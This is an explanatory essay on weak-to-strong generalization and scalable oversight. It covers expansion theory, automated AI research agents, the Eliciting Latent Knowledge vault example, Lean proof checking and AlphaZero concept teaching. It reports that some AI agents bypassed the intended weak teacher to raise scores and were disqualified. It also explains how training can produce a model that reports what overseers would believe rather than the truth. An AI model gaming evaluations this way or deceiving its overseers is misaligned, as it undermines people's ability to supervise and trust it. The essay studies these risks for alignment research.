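Suppose a review calls a film "an incredible waste of two hours" and the rule labels it positive. Another review calls the film "a horrible waste of two hours", which means nearly the same thing, and gets the correct label, negative. A student that gives similar sentences the same label can't copy the mistake without also mislabeling the second review.

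Lang and colleagues turn this into a condition that they call expansion. Take any reasonably large set U of wrongly labelled examples, and let N(U) be the examples similar to them. The condition is that

P(N(U) | correctly labelled) > c · P(U | wrongly labelled).

If c is 2, for instance, a set that makes up 10% of the wrongly labelled reviews must have neighbours that make up more than 20% of the correctly labelled ones. The student must also give neighbours the same label most of the time, and the teacher must be wrong about less than half of each class. Researchers can, in principle, check expansion on a finite sample. Lang and colleagues found some evidence of it in real data, though their tests were limited.

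The grandmother who calls every toadstool a mushroom fails the condition on the teacher because she mislabels every member of one class. A toadstool's neighbours are mostly other toadstools, which she also mislabels, so nothing stops the student from copying her mistake.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) builds on this work and emphasizes "overlap" examples, which have both a feature the teacher can use and one that only the student can use. Suppose a gatherer recognizes poisonous fungi only by the cup at the base, and her student also notices a faint tint in the gills. The student can learn from fungi with both features that the tint goes with poison, and can then recognize a poisonous fungus whose cup has rotted away, which the gatherer would miss.

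### Replications, limits and a very high score

Later experiments have reproduced the basic effect in other settings. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025), models had to carry out a series of actions instead of giving one answer. A student trained on a weaker model's attempts consistently did better than that model, and recovered up to 39.4% of the performance of a student trained on experts' attempts. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger improvements when teacher and student were close in size, as Burns and colleagues had found in chess.

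A student usually can't reach the ceiling just by training on more of the same labels. In the framework of *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), training on weak labels doesn't lead to the right answer, however much data there is, because the labels are biased. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) similarly derives that the student improves early in training and then stalls at a level set by the noise in its supervisor's labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) warns against training for too long.

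How good the student can get also depends heavily on the theorist's assumptions. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study simple two-layer networks in which the student's error can shrink as the square of the teacher's. Leaving constants aside, a teacher with an error of 0.1 could then produce a student with an error of 0.01. Under other conditions, the same networks show no improvement. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that earlier theories all gave the student some advantage, such as greater capacity or training that stops early, and examines whether the student needs one.

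Teacher and student may also make the same mistakes independently. *CritICL* (2026) reports that small and large models from the same family fail in similar ways, much more than models from different families do. A student from the same family as its teacher might therefore judge the teacher's labels poorly, because it would accept the same wrong answers.

One remedy is to discard labels that are probably wrong. *Trust Functions* (2026) presents a method that learns when to trust the teacher, and reports almost no loss in performance compared with training on correct labels. It also notes that confident but wrong labels do the most damage on examples unlike those the teacher learned from. A human supervising a very capable system would often be working with such examples.

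The highest published score for a hard version of the problem came from AI agents. Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a small model to teach a larger one which chatbot answers people prefer (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

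One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.93, makes little use of the weak labels at first. A model comparing two answers should choose the same one regardless of their order. The method searches the large model's internal activity for a direction that is consistent in this way, without using any labels. Such a direction separates better answers from worse ones but doesn't show which end is better, so the method uses the small model's labels to decide. If the large model already has the category, the teacher supplies only one binary choice at this stage. The method then trains the large model mostly on examples where the direction and the label agree.

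The score of 0.97 needs some caution, because the agents could submit as many attempts as they liked to a program that stored the correct labels and returned their PGR. Someone supervising a more capable system would have no such program. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method also worked on new data, with a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best reached 0.75 in mathematics but made coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was half a point, which could have been chance.

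Some agents also found ways to bypass the teacher. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and told the student to choose it. In coding, where the task was to judge whether a program was correct, an agent ran the program and read the result. The researchers disqualified these attempts.

### Learning what the supervisor will say

A student trained on a supervisor's labels could learn to sort things correctly or to predict what the supervisor will say. If the supervisor makes mistakes, predicting her answers fits the labels better than sorting correctly does.

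Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery too complicated for its owners to follow. The owners watch through a camera, but a thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The system runs the vault, so it may represent what has happened. The owners want to train it to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?"

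The owners of an AI system with a camera can train it to answer questions, using cases they have judged for themselves. This training could produce what "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" calls a direct translator, which reports what the system knows. It could also produce a human simulator, which reports what the owners would believe if they saw the camera's picture.

Suppose the owners label 1,000 cases, including ten that they wrongly label "still there" because a thief has fooled the camera. The direct translator matches 990 of the labels and the human simulator matches all 1,000, so training favours the simulator. The owners can't remove the ten bad cases because they don't know which ones they are. Even if they could, or if no thief had ever fooled them, the translator and the simulator would both match every label, and which one the system became would depend on how it happened to generalize.

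More labels of the same kind don't help, just as more of the grandmother's labels wouldn't help with toadstools. The owners say "still there" whenever they see a diamond on camera, even if the camera is showing them a picture of one. The system may already represent the difference between the diamond and a picture, but it can't learn from the owners' labels that they were asking about the real diamond.

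Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered several ways of favouring the translator and looked for a counterexample to each. One proposal is to prefer simple answering procedures, in the hope that translating the system's representation into human terms is simpler than simulating a person. But the system might represent the vault very differently from the way we do, with nothing that corresponds neatly to "diamond". Translating could then be more complicated than simulating. Something similar happened on a small scale with the network that learned Othello, which didn't divide the discs by colour as people do.

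Burns and colleagues found some of this kind of imitation in their students. When the gap between the models was large, a student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the teacher's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points, but the researchers could find that moment only by looking at the correct answers. Students also agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. If a teacher is right about 70 examples in 100 and its student agrees with it on 80, the two must share at least ten mistakes.

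More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did. But this might not carry over to human supervisors, because a model pretrained on human writing has had a lot of practice predicting what people say, while the large students had not learned to predict small models during pretraining. Burns and colleagues mention this as a reason their results may be too optimistic.

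### Checking a proof without understanding it

Imitating the supervisor does no harm if the supervisor can't be fooled. Mathematics comes close to this because a computer can check a proof. Mathematicians can write a proof in a language called Lean, in enough detail for a program to confirm that each step follows from the ones before it. The program applies fixed rules to the shapes of the symbols, and it doesn't understand mathematics any more than Searle understood Chinese. It can't explain why a theorem is interesting or find a proof itself.

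A proof checker can supervise a system that is more capable than it is. If the checker accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms, even if the proof uses ideas that no mathematician has ever had. A model that learned to predict the checker's verdict would have learned to tell valid proofs from invalid ones.

The checker doesn't test whether the theorem is the one somebody wanted. For example, one conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a careless author defined "prime" in Lean as "odd", the proof would be easy, since any even number above 2 is 1 plus another odd number. The checker would accept it, and only someone who knows what a prime is could notice the mistake. So people still need to understand the concepts in the statement of a theorem, though not the ones used only in its proof.

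In August 2026, OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a selection of results by one of its models on long-standing open problems. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model had put all ten arguments into Lean.

The October 2026 release was much larger and less thoroughly checked. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Many of the proofs have Lean versions, and OpenAI says that some of those without one could contain errors. It has promised to add more Lean versions, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved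 by its unreleased model*.

Whether a proof is written in Lean matters most for famous problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question in theoretical computer science, and says that mathematicians have not confirmed the headline results. For a proof in Lean, they have to check the statement and definitions, which may take up a few pages. Without Lean, they have to follow the whole argument, which can take months or years. A plausible step can also fool a human referee, so a model trained to satisfy referees could learn to write convincing proofs instead of correct ones.

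Most of what people want from AI systems can't be checked the way Lean checks proofs. Even a program that passes its tests can be dangerous. Criticism is a weaker form of checking, but it may be more widely available. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model criticizes a strong model's answers instead of supplying labels, and the strong model's answers improve as it learns from the criticism. A critic can point out a contradiction or a missing case without knowing the right answer, as Socrates did with Theaetetus. But it can't object to a mistake it doesn't notice, so it wouldn't help the owners of the vault.

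### Grandmasters who learned from a machine

The owners of the vault could also try to learn what the system knows. Researchers have tested this in chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, as AlphaGo Zero had learned Go, and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find concepts in AlphaZero that human players lack and teach them to grandmasters.

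The researchers looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that accompanied its choice of one plan over another. They kept those that seemed to be missing from human games and that another network could learn from examples. For each pattern they kept, they chose positions in which the concept it represented mattered most.

Four top grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in some of these positions. They then studied examples that showed the moves AlphaZero preferred, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four improved, but with so few players, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice with unusual positions.

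The grandmasters learned from examples rather than a definition, as the granddaughter learned "chanterelle". The researchers needed only a way to find the concept inside AlphaZero and to pick positions that showed it. They didn't have to be able to play those positions themselves.

A supervisor who learned a new concept like this could label cases that used to fool her. The owners of the vault might learn to recognize the signs of a picture in front of the lens. But Schut and colleagues chose concepts partly because they were teachable, so their results don't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts a person could learn. Chess players can also test a new idea by playing it out, whereas the owners would have to open the vault to test theirs.
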